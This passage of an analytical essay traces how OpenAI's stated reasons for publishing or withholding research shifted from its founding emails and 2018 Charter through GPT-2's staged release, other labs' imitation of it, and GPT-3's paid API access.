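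Like MIRI, the lab had no product to protect, so these proposals are good evidence that safety was an early reason for restraint. But they didn't yet require the founders to withhold anything, because the rule covered only technology that could endanger humanity, and nobody at the lab had any. Altman was also writing to Musk, who was wealthy and deeply worried about AI. In the same October exchange, he asked Musk for a $100 million commitment and for another $30 million over five years.

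### Openness as a way to hire

OpenAI's founders expected to compete for researchers with companies that paid much more. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Musk in November 2015 that the launch announcement should appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire and present OpenAI as a neutral group that collaborated widely. Musk thought the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent." On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff large counteroffers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

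Even after the raises, OpenAI paid less than its competitors. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Brockman said that Apple was offering $550,000 in cash and that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple still banned its AI researchers from publishing at the time. Brockman didn't say that the ban was the reason, but a lab that paid less than its competitors would have had good reason to want to be known for openness.

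Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk on January 2, 2016 that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous. He linked to a critical post on the blog Slate Star Codex. The first published versions of the exchange hid his name, which now appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Hassabis had an interest in discouraging a lab that was trying to hire the same people as DeepMind, but Ilya Sutskever accepted much of his argument within an hour of Musk forwarding it.

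In his reply, Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff," in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. If that happened and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, OpenAI's publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open." Everyone should benefit from the finished technology, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

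In this email, Sutskever gives a safety reason for secrecy later and a self-interested reason for openness now. In the inequality B > m × v, the benefit of publishing (B) was large because it helped with hiring, while a month of lead (v) earned OpenAI nothing. The plan would have led to secrecy even without a hard takeoff, because OpenAI would eventually have found hiring easier or had a lead worth protecting. Sutskever didn't say what should happen if openness stopped helping recruitment before AI became dangerous.

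In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, Brockman wrote that OpenAI thought giving research away was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology." He added that the benefits of the research would still go to the world.

Brockman was prepared to give a journalist the same safety reason that Sutskever had given in private, as one would expect if both men believed it. But Brockman's draft left out recruitment and said OpenAI would always do whatever helped the world most. The founders did present openness, rather than secrecy, as purely public-spirited when it also served their own interests.

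### Helping Google "for free"

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a progress report that mentioned DeepMind's use of an OpenAI algorithm. DeepMind had used OpenAI's published method to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, and said so in its papers. Sutskever listed this alongside OpenAI's own achievements, which suggests that he saw a competitor's use of OpenAI's work as a success at that point.

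By then OpenAI was also worried about money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips used for training) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that AI able to do most human work could eventually be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI took in about $33 million in 2017, mostly donations, while DeepMind had spent around $250 million the year before.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla in June 2017, thought this difference changed the case for publishing. On January 31, 2018, he sent Musk a chart of submissions to a leading AI conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the most active universities. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and asked Karpathy what to do.

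Karpathy replied that progress came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure. He said the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and anyone could copy a new one from a paper almost immediately. Google could then run it on far more computers than OpenAI had. A lab that couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open might therefore be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free."

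Early the next morning Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right," but his own comment was about Tesla. Karpathy wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, his own employer, whose car sales could pay for the research. His argument about openness supported that merger, and he didn't tell OpenAI to stop publishing. The published emails don't include a reply to that argument from OpenAI's leaders.

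His argument was commercial in that it concerned OpenAI's advantage over a competitor, although OpenAI had no customers to lose. But the founders also thought a DeepMind victory would be dangerous. Musk had written in 2016 that it would be "really bad news," and in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried that Hassabis could use AI to become a dictator. For them, the fear of a DeepMind victory and the commercial reason led to the same conclusion.

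The fear may have been mistaken. After some of the emails came out, Nando de Freitas, a former senior DeepMind researcher, called most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He accused Musk and OpenAI's leaders of abusing the lab's openness.

Brockman had sent Musk his own plan late on January 31, a few hours before Musk forwarded Karpathy's. He called "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to put more effort into safety, refuse to take part in a reckless race, and "be perceived" as providing a public good to researchers. He hoped its example would keep other labs honest and open. He also wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing," to explain why a count of conference papers undervalued OpenAI, but he didn't connect this with danger or secrecy. Two months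 before OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, he still regarded openness as useful to the company.

### The Charter's sentence about publishing

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on April 2, 2018, a week before OpenAI published it. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied, "Sounds fine." OpenAI then changed a few words, but not the sentence about publishing research. That sentence follows a commitment to provide "public goods" that help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

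| Wording | What OpenAI says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research" | Publishing is one of the public goods it currently provides | What it already withholds, and whether other public goods could replace publishing |
| "but we expect that" | This is a forecast | When the change will come, who will decide, and on what evidence |
| "safety and security concerns" | The cause will be a danger of some kind | Whether that means misuse, theft, a race, or all of them |
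| "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" | It will publish less | How much less, and whether this covers code and weights as well as papers |
| "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research" | The same concerns make this research more important to share | How much of it OpenAI will actually share |

The last clause is weaker than a promise to publish more safety research, since OpenAI could consider sharing important and still do little of it. The clause does suggest checking whether a lab shares its safety research, but that would mainly identify labs that withhold this research too. Sharing it while keeping capability methods secret would also be consistent with a commercial motive, as it is at Anthropic.

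The April 2018 clause about safety and security closely resembles what Sutskever wrote in January 2016 and what Brockman prepared for *Wired*, so the idea can't have come from Karpathy's email. The word "security" may be newer. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely, though they were discussing OpenAI's structure and funding, not its papers.

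OpenAI was also describing specific misuse in public. In February 2018 it had helped produce a report on malicious uses of AI, which Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, summarized for Congress nine days after the Charter appeared. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he said that technology that existed or soon would could help people hack computers, fake videos of politicians, or turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers. He said ordinary controls on dangerous technology wouldn't work well for software that spreads easily and runs on standard hardware, and he wanted developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses." Clark attached the Charter to his testimony, so it is natural to read the Charter's safety concerns as concerns about misuse. He also complained that companies developing self-driving cars withheld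 their performance data as proprietary, which made progress hard to measure.

When OpenAI wrote the Charter, it also knew that it faced commercial pressure. It wrote that it would need "to marshal substantial resources" and had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," but it didn't connect either point with publishing. A week before Altman sent the draft, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported that Altman was designing a way for four or five large companies to invest in OpenAI. She wrote that they seemed willing to do it "just for access reasons," but didn't say what they would get access to. If she meant the technology, OpenAI already had a reason not to give it away, because investors would pay less for something anyone could download.

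That is circumstantial evidence that the Charter left out a commercial reason. But the Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. This is evidence on the other side, since a company mindful of its promises to investors would not usually offer to help a rival. However, OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified, so it may never have to help one.

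OpenAI's founders correctly forecast in the 2018 Charter that it would publish less, but they gave safety and security as the reasons. Sutskever later said of GPT-4 that competition mattered more than safety at that point. The founders may have foreseen a commercial motive and left it out of the Charter, or they may have believed their forecast and failed to anticipate how a successful product would affect them.

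### Openness disappears from the paperwork

OpenAI removed promises of openness from two less prominent documents. One is the mission statement in the nonprofit's annual tax returns, which the US tax authority can use to judge whether an organization deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 version ended by saying that OpenAI was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." OpenAI dropped that sentence in the 2018 version.

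The change doesn't confirm the Charter, because it comes without an explanation and its date is uncertain. Nonprofits normally file a return after the year it covers, so OpenAI may have cut the sentence as late as 2019, after it had withheld GPT-2. The statement is also weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019 but kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" until the 2024 version.

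The other document is OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI (2025) quoted two versions in a court motion in Musk's case. In December 2015, OpenAI pledged to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." In April 2020, two months before it began selling access to GPT-3, it changed "open source technology" to "distribute it." The new wording fits hosted access much better, because a company can distribute a technology through a paid service. But "when applicable" had always allowed OpenAI not to open source some of its technology.

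By 2026 OpenAI's stated principles no longer mentioned publishing research either. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman wanted to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" through products and cheap computing power. He promised continued work on technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and cooperation with other labs and governments on serious safety problems, but he didn't commit to sharing safety research, as the Charter had.

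Altman also called the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" in retrospect. When discussing adaptability, he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change." He didn't explain in the post why publishing, which had its own sentence in 2018, is no longer among those principles.

### What the lawsuit left undecided

Altman published those principles the day before the jury trial in Musk's lawsuit began. Musk claimed that he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but sufficient for a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The trial might have settled what OpenAI had promised about openness.

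Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't settle which reason came first. Nine jurors deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).

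Both sides also chose which of the early emails to emphasize. In March, OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's first complaint by quoting Sutskever's 2016 email to show that Musk had known the science might not be shared. The main text of its post ended the quotation with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment, so readers saw that a founder planned to be less open as AI advanced, but not that he considered openness a hiring strategy. In December, OpenAI (2024) released more emails with whole passages blacked out.

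The lawsuit was also mainly about money and control. It produced many messages about shares and board seats but few about papers, and hardly any between the people who worked on the Charter. Some conversations were never written down. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk in person because he "would prefer not to put either of those in email."

Even private emails to Musk weren't necessarily candid. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in a private note that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie." In January he told Musk that OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but he was more frank about his doubts in the note. Musk cared about safety and openness, and the founders had good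 reason to stress whatever he wanted to hear.

Litigants chose which emails to release, which weakens the evidence about competition more than the evidence about safety. Altman did propose a veto on dangerous releases in 2015, whatever other emails were left out. The founders' early safety reason is therefore well established, even if they sometimes used it to please a donor. It is less certain that Karpathy was the first person at OpenAI to make a commercial argument for secrecy, since someone could have made one earlier in a phone call or an unreleased message. But Musk's lawyers had strong reason to look for an earlier one, and none seems to have come out at the trial.

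## Whether GPT-2 made later secrecy normal

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Four years later it withheld the methods behind GPT-4 as well, this time citing competition as one of its reasons. The GPT-2 decision probably made it more acceptable to withhold a model. It seems to have contributed much less to secrecy about methods, because OpenAI published most of GPT-2's method, and labs that followed its example mostly published theirs too.

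### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and at first released only the smallest, mainly because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today," and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also quoted its Charter's forecast that it would publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of the concerns behind that forecast.

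In May OpenAI started calling its approach staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out.

| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Researchers argued over the decision |
| May | 355 million | A University of Washington team built a similar model, Grover, and gave the largest version to researchers who asked |
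| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University posted a copy of the 1.5-billion version two days later |
| November | 1.5 billion | Salesforce and Google had already released larger models |

Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get convincing text from the model, how soon others would copy it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. By May it thought many groups could train something like the 355-million-parameter version themselves, so there was less point in withholding it.

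Four outside groups also studied the larger versions under an agreement with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed the text, and a center at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could detect GPT-2's writing. In August OpenAI reported Cornell's finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious.

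By November, OpenAI was ready to release the largest version of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI counted the small size of the last increase in favor of release. The Middlebury group had shown that it could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

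The credibility scores are a poor argument for release. The largest version scored only 0.19 above the one OpenAI had released in August, but 0.84 above the one it released in May. A lab that compares each model only with its last release can gradually end up releasing a model it would have refused to release at the start.

The lack of misuse is better evidence, though OpenAI acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat. A copy of the full model had been online since August, and nobody seems to have flooded the internet with its output, so the fears raised in February were at least premature.

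OpenAI also acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. The delay could hardly have been protecting anyone by then, but OpenAI finished the staged release to give the field an example of a complete one.

### What OpenAI's staff wanted

Shevlane asked OpenAI staff how they had reached the decision. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, described colleagues experimenting with GPT-2 during 2018 and asking people whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release it before that November's US elections. Around the end of the year, Cameron generated false stories about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus while sitting in an airport, and was startled by how good the output had become. Colleagues who saw the samples grew more worried too.

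Cameron said that withholding GPT-2 was not only about misuse but also "a symbolic thing," and another member of the policy team agreed. They expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to the idea of holding some back. Cameron thought that if the field didn't start while the idea still seemed like a joke, it wouldn't be ready when the danger was serious.

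They also wanted to act before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had written about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron expected Google to publish such a model in the usual way and wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first.

These recollections come from people with a reason to defend the decision. But "symbolic" is an unflattering word for a safety measure, and someone inventing a justification would probably have made GPT-2 itself sound more dangerous. The interviews suggest that the safety reason was sincere and partly about later models. They also show that making restraint more normal was one of the aims, not something critics read into the episode afterward.

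### How outsiders copied GPT-2

Staged release could delay misuse only if nobody else published an equivalent model. Shevlane puts the cost of the computing power to train one at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many groups could afford.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its secrecy had made the project more attractive to him. He had never used this type of model before, and the work took him about 200 hours. He said the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need." His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

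OpenAI's Jack Clark and some colleagues called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use such a model. This worried him somewhat, but he still planned to release his. Then a researcher at MIRI, which had made its own work secret by default the year before, gave him a different argument. GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much harm, the researcher said, but before anyone built something really dangerous, researchers needed a custom of letting one another take time over releases. Leahy, who described the existing custom as "publish everything or we will make fun of you," agreed at once and kept his model private.

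Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students at Brown, did publish their copy. They had wanted to study the full GPT-2 but hadn't got access. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing power, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000.

Google supplied computing power for both of these projects, and for Grover and Salesforce's model. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's cloud computing team wanted more research that ran on its chips, because companies that built on the work would have to pay to use them. The team asked the students to release their model quietly. Google's commercial interest therefore helped to undo OpenAI's restraint by making a model more open.

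Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

### Publicity, science and delay

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a demonstration while it kept the model from everyone else. Many researchers resented learning about GPT-2 after reporters did. OpenAI was also trying to raise money at the time. One researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best result on a standard text-prediction test by only 0.8 points, and sarcastically concluded that it was therefore dangerous.

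Shevlane thinks any lab would have had trouble avoiding this charge. A new and powerful ability brings a lab both credit and risk, so warning about the risk also seems like claiming the credit. University researchers already felt that company labs got too much attention. OpenAI did want attention, because it was trying to start a debate, but the same headlines could also help it raise money, and the interviews can't separate those two benefits.

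Other critics said OpenAI was preventing researchers from finding defenses. Researchers outside the partner groups had to wait for each public release. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it," because attackers would eventually build better models and nobody would have a defense. His group had asked OpenAI for access and was offered only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, so it built its own model.

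Zellers's answer was a program that detects machine-written text, but OpenAI found that such programs weren't accurate enough to work alone. Its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. To use invented figures for the rest, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five of every six flags would be wrong.

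Even so, OpenAI probably gave too few researchers access. Both Grover and the Brown copy came from people who had hoped to study GPT-2 itself, so wider access might have prevented two of the releases that undercut the plan. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out.

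Critics also expected others to copy GPT-2 so quickly that withholding it would be useless. A New York University professor thought one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. OpenAI had claimed only that it could limit who reproduced the model at first and give people time to talk.

Some people outside OpenAI defended its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. Howard made the case for release because he thought that side had received less careful attention, but he didn't claim to know which choice was right.

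### The precedent at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2 model could have made later secrecy easier by setting a precedent inside OpenAI, giving other labs language to explain why they withheld work, leading them to copy the decision, or weakening researchers' objections.

GPT-2's role as a precedent is easiest to trace. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that selling hosted access to later models was a way of "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2." In 2021 OpenAI also used staged release for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

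But GPT-2 set a precedent only for delaying release. OpenAI published the whole model within nine months, while it kept the weights of its later language models private for years. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for an open language model, "our first since GPT-2" (Willison, 2025). GPT-2 may have made it easier for OpenAI to start withholding weights, but that can't explain why the company kept doing so for so long.

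A month earlier, OpenAI had argued about GPT-2 with one of the people who planned its release. OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AI to become world-changing in a single jump. It had therefore practiced for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution," giving GPT-2 as the example. Now it expected gradual progress, so it preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them, which it calls iterative deployment.

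Miles Brundage, a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement who later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He wrote that "none of it" was motivated by a belief in sudden jumps. He feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI didn't respond when Nolan asked for comment.

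Brundage is mostly right about the motives, judging by what staff told Shevlane a few years earlier. The staff worried about elections and fake news, and none of the reasons OpenAI published in 2019 depended on a sudden jump. OpenAI has a point too, because its staff were partly practising for more dangerous models, although people can practise for gradual progress as well as for a jump.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version of OpenAI's text that was harsher about GPT-2 and called the caution "disproportionate." Mowshowitz worried that people would conclude OpenAI had just looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. Jack Clark had tried to explain the mistake in 2024, after he moved to Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Clark compared the decision to a trader's bet that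 was right about what would happen but wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's quality for about $20. *gpt2 five years on* reports that Clark had also come to distrust policies designed for one specific future, and preferred a few that would be good in any future.

By 2025, OpenAI was citing GPT-2 as a reason to release products and learn from them, and no longer as a model of responsible restraint. Yet it had still not released the weights of its newer language models. Keeping weights private seems to have become normal practice, although OpenAI may have had separate safety reasons for withholding each later model.

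### The labs that followed OpenAI

Several labs copied OpenAI's restraint within months, for largely noncommercial reasons. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger version before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that this seemed fair because the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI's work. AI21, an Israeli lab, thought people exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it.

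Nvidia withheld the weights of Megatron, which was more than five times the size of GPT-2. Cameron believed that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, and that OpenAI had changed what the press expected of AI companies by talking about the dangers for so long. In early 2020, Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model, which Cameron attributed to the same concerns about generated text.

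Google withheld its chatbot Meena in January 2020, saying it was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing it. Shevlane couldn't get interviews with the researchers behind the decisions at Google and Microsoft. Both companies had their own reasons to be careful, including the memory of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and might have done the same without GPT-2. The smaller labs are clearer cases of imitation because they mentioned OpenAI.

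Companies could also adopt the custom of restraint more easily than universities, and they would later profit most from it. They already reviewed papers before publication and employed lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worried about risky releases. A European doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can tell a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do." At a dinner in March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, discussed whether labs should check papers for possible misuse. The guests didn't agree, but one senior person from a major lab left keen to consider adding such a check.

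The vocabulary spread as well. The Stanford report built its proposal around staged release, and Solaiman found in 2023 that some people still recommended the method while others disputed it. Labs could also use the language of responsibility to justify publishing. Before Salesforce released its model in September 2019, its researchers consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave them a list of questions, such as how the work might have changed society in 20 years. The staff didn't recommend releasing the model. Salesforce mentioned the consultation in its paper but told Shevlane that its answers to the questions were confidential.

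OpenAI's Charter had already given safety as a reason to publish less, so the company hardly needed GPT-2 to make that argument. GPT-2 probably helped other labs more, because after 2019 they could say they were withholding a model over possible misuse, and readers would recognize this as something labs did.

### Researchers' objections

GPT-2 led some researchers to act differently, though many of them didn't change their minds. Leahy is the only person in Shevlane's account who completely reversed his view. Zellers held back the largest version of Grover for a few months because some colleagues considered such models dangerous, and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way." He published it in September, once other large models were available.

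In interviews that continued until 2021, many researchers still defended open sharing. Some said knowledge is good for society on the whole. Others said governments should deal with misuse, or that someone else would publish the same work anyway. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and nobody seems to have surveyed opinion before and after GPT-2, but nothing suggests that objections to secrecy had disappeared. In 2022 BigScience built and released BLOOM partly because its members objected to a few companies controlling access to large models.

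Some researchers later left Google DeepMind over its publication rules, which suggests that the handling of GPT-2 had not reduced opposition to secrecy.

### T5 and the published methods

Google let anyone download T5 a few weeks before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2. T5 was about seven times the size of the largest GPT-2, so if OpenAI had already made it normal to withhold large language models, Google's release should have been controversial.

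One explanation is that people saw T5 as a different kind of model from GPT-2. Researchers used T5 mainly for tasks such as translating, summarizing and answering questions, while OpenAI's warning was about long passages of invented text. Google withheld its chatbot Meena three months after releasing T5, although Meena had only 2.6 billion weights. If so, GPT-2 helped establish a narrower custom of caution with models that chat or write freely. That custom fits a concern about misuse better than a commercial motive, since Google gave T5 away even though it was expensive to train.

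Google also had no policy of following OpenAI's example. In a single year, its cloud team sponsored copies of GPT-2, some of its researchers released T5, and others prepared to withhold Meena.

Secrecy about methods came much later than GPT-2. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset and training code but published most of the rest of its method, and labs that copied its restraint mostly published their methods too. Nvidia even published Megatron's training code. In 2022, developers of models like GPT-3 still almost always disclosed the architecture and hyperparameters.

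This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 led to the secrecy of 2023. If the episode had made it acceptable to withhold methods, some lab would probably have done so in the next three years, while the example was recent. Instead, the leading labs changed their practice within a few months of ChatGPT's success.

Leahy and the Brown students needed little help in their attempts to replicate GPT-2 because the paper and most of the code were public. OpenAI might have concluded that keeping a model out of circulation meant withholding the method too, which would have been a safety reason for secrecy. The staff Shevlane interviewed seem to have relied instead on the cost of training to limit copying. One of them argued that when a model costs millions of dollars to train, few others can copy it, so the developer keeps its influence over how people use it. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture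 in its 2020 paper, although it offered the model only through hosted access.

### If OpenAI had released GPT-2 at once

If OpenAI had published all four versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, labs would have started withholding models later than they did only if at least some of those that held back in 2019 and 2020 did so because of OpenAI. Hugging Face and AI21 very likely did, Nvidia probably did, and it is uncertain whether Google and Microsoft did.

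If GPT-2 made later secrecy normal, then without it OpenAI would also have released GPT-3's weights in 2020, or at least hesitated longer before withholding them. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI needed something to sell after Microsoft's investment. Without GPT-2, the custom of withholding weights might have begun only a year or so later, when it became profitable.

If OpenAI had not held back GPT-2, labs would have kept publishing their methods beyond 2023 only if the decisions about GPT-4 and Google's papers depended on people being used to restraint. Messages in which managers cited GPT-2, or in which staff accepted the new rules because of it, would support that. The emails released in Musk's lawsuit contain so little about papers that the absence of such messages isn't informative. The timing and the reasons that OpenAI and Google staff gave both point to competition as the cause.

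It is easier to believe that secrecy would have come about differently if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2. The first famous language model that a lab withheld would then probably have been GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling. Researchers who called the GPT-2 decision a publicity stunt would have had a simpler complaint about a paid product, and OpenAI would have found it harder to present withholding the weights as a safety measure. This argument assumes only that people judge a practice partly by how it began. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 when it withheld the model, and it could cite that decision when it began charging for GPT-3.

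## From GPT-3's paid access to GPT-4's missing details

In 2020 OpenAI published most of GPT-3's method but kept the weights and sold access to the model. In 2023 it kept GPT-4's weights and also withheld most of the method. It gave both safety and commercial reasons each time. Selling access to GPT-3 while keeping the weights fit both kinds of reason about equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist said that competition was a much bigger reason than safety for the GPT-4 decision.

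### What the GPT-3 paper disclosed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) contains nearly everything a reader would need to plan a copy of GPT-3. It lists the number of layers, their width and the main training settings for each of the eight versions trained, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The design was the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers used only nearby earlier words.

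"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also lists the five sources of the model's training data, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. A filtered copy of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, supplied 60%. The paper even reports an embarrassing mistake. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

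Outsiders could do a lot with these numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and read 300 billion tokens, so training took about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

That is very close to the published estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ that Shevlane cites. A rival could divide the figure by the speed of its own chips to estimate how long a copy would take and what it would cost.

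OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and code. The paper describes two of the five sources of training data only as collections of books from the internet, named Books1 and Books2, and doesn't list the titles.

### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI announced its API in June 2020. In answer to the question of why it hadn't open-sourced the models instead, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

- Revenue: selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts."
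- Size: the models were "very expensive to run," so few besides larger companies could have benefited from the technology.
- Misuse: an API "allows us to more easily respond to misuse of the technology." OpenAI thought it "inherently safer" to start with limited access and broaden it, because nobody can adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to be harmful.

Hosted access served all three because every request had to pass through computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could charge for each request, supply the hardware to answer it, and refuse customers who broke the rules.

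| Reason | What hosted access allowed | Could OpenAI have released the weights too? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | OpenAI could charge for using the model | Not without letting competitors sell the same model |
| Size | Small businesses didn't need their own hardware | Yes |
| Misuse | OpenAI could review uses and cut customers off | Not without losing that control |

The size of the models was a good reason to offer an API but not a good reason to keep the weights private. OpenAI could have sold access to small businesses and still let universities and larger companies download the model. OpenAI may have noticed this itself, since when it explained the decision years later in a comment to a US government agency, it repeated the reasons about revenue and misuse but left out size.

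Misuse is a better reason, but it doesn't cover the whole GPT-3 family. OpenAI also kept the four smallest versions private, though they had between 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, about the same as the four versions of GPT-2 that anyone could already download. They had learned from more text, so they may have written somewhat better than GPT-2, but they don't seem much more dangerous. Selling access to the family gave OpenAI a clearer reason to keep all of it private, though it may just have found one rule for every version easier to follow.

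There is decent evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously anyway. It reviewed each customer's product before launch, asking who the users would be and how freely they could generate text. It was strictest about products that let people generate a lot of text on any subject. These restrictions must have cost it some sales. They also protected its reputation, which matters to a company with a new product, but a lab interested only in revenue could have managed with looser rules.

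### Microsoft's investment and license

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019, it wrote that its research required a lot of capital for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). It said the obvious way to get the money was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." Instead, it planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

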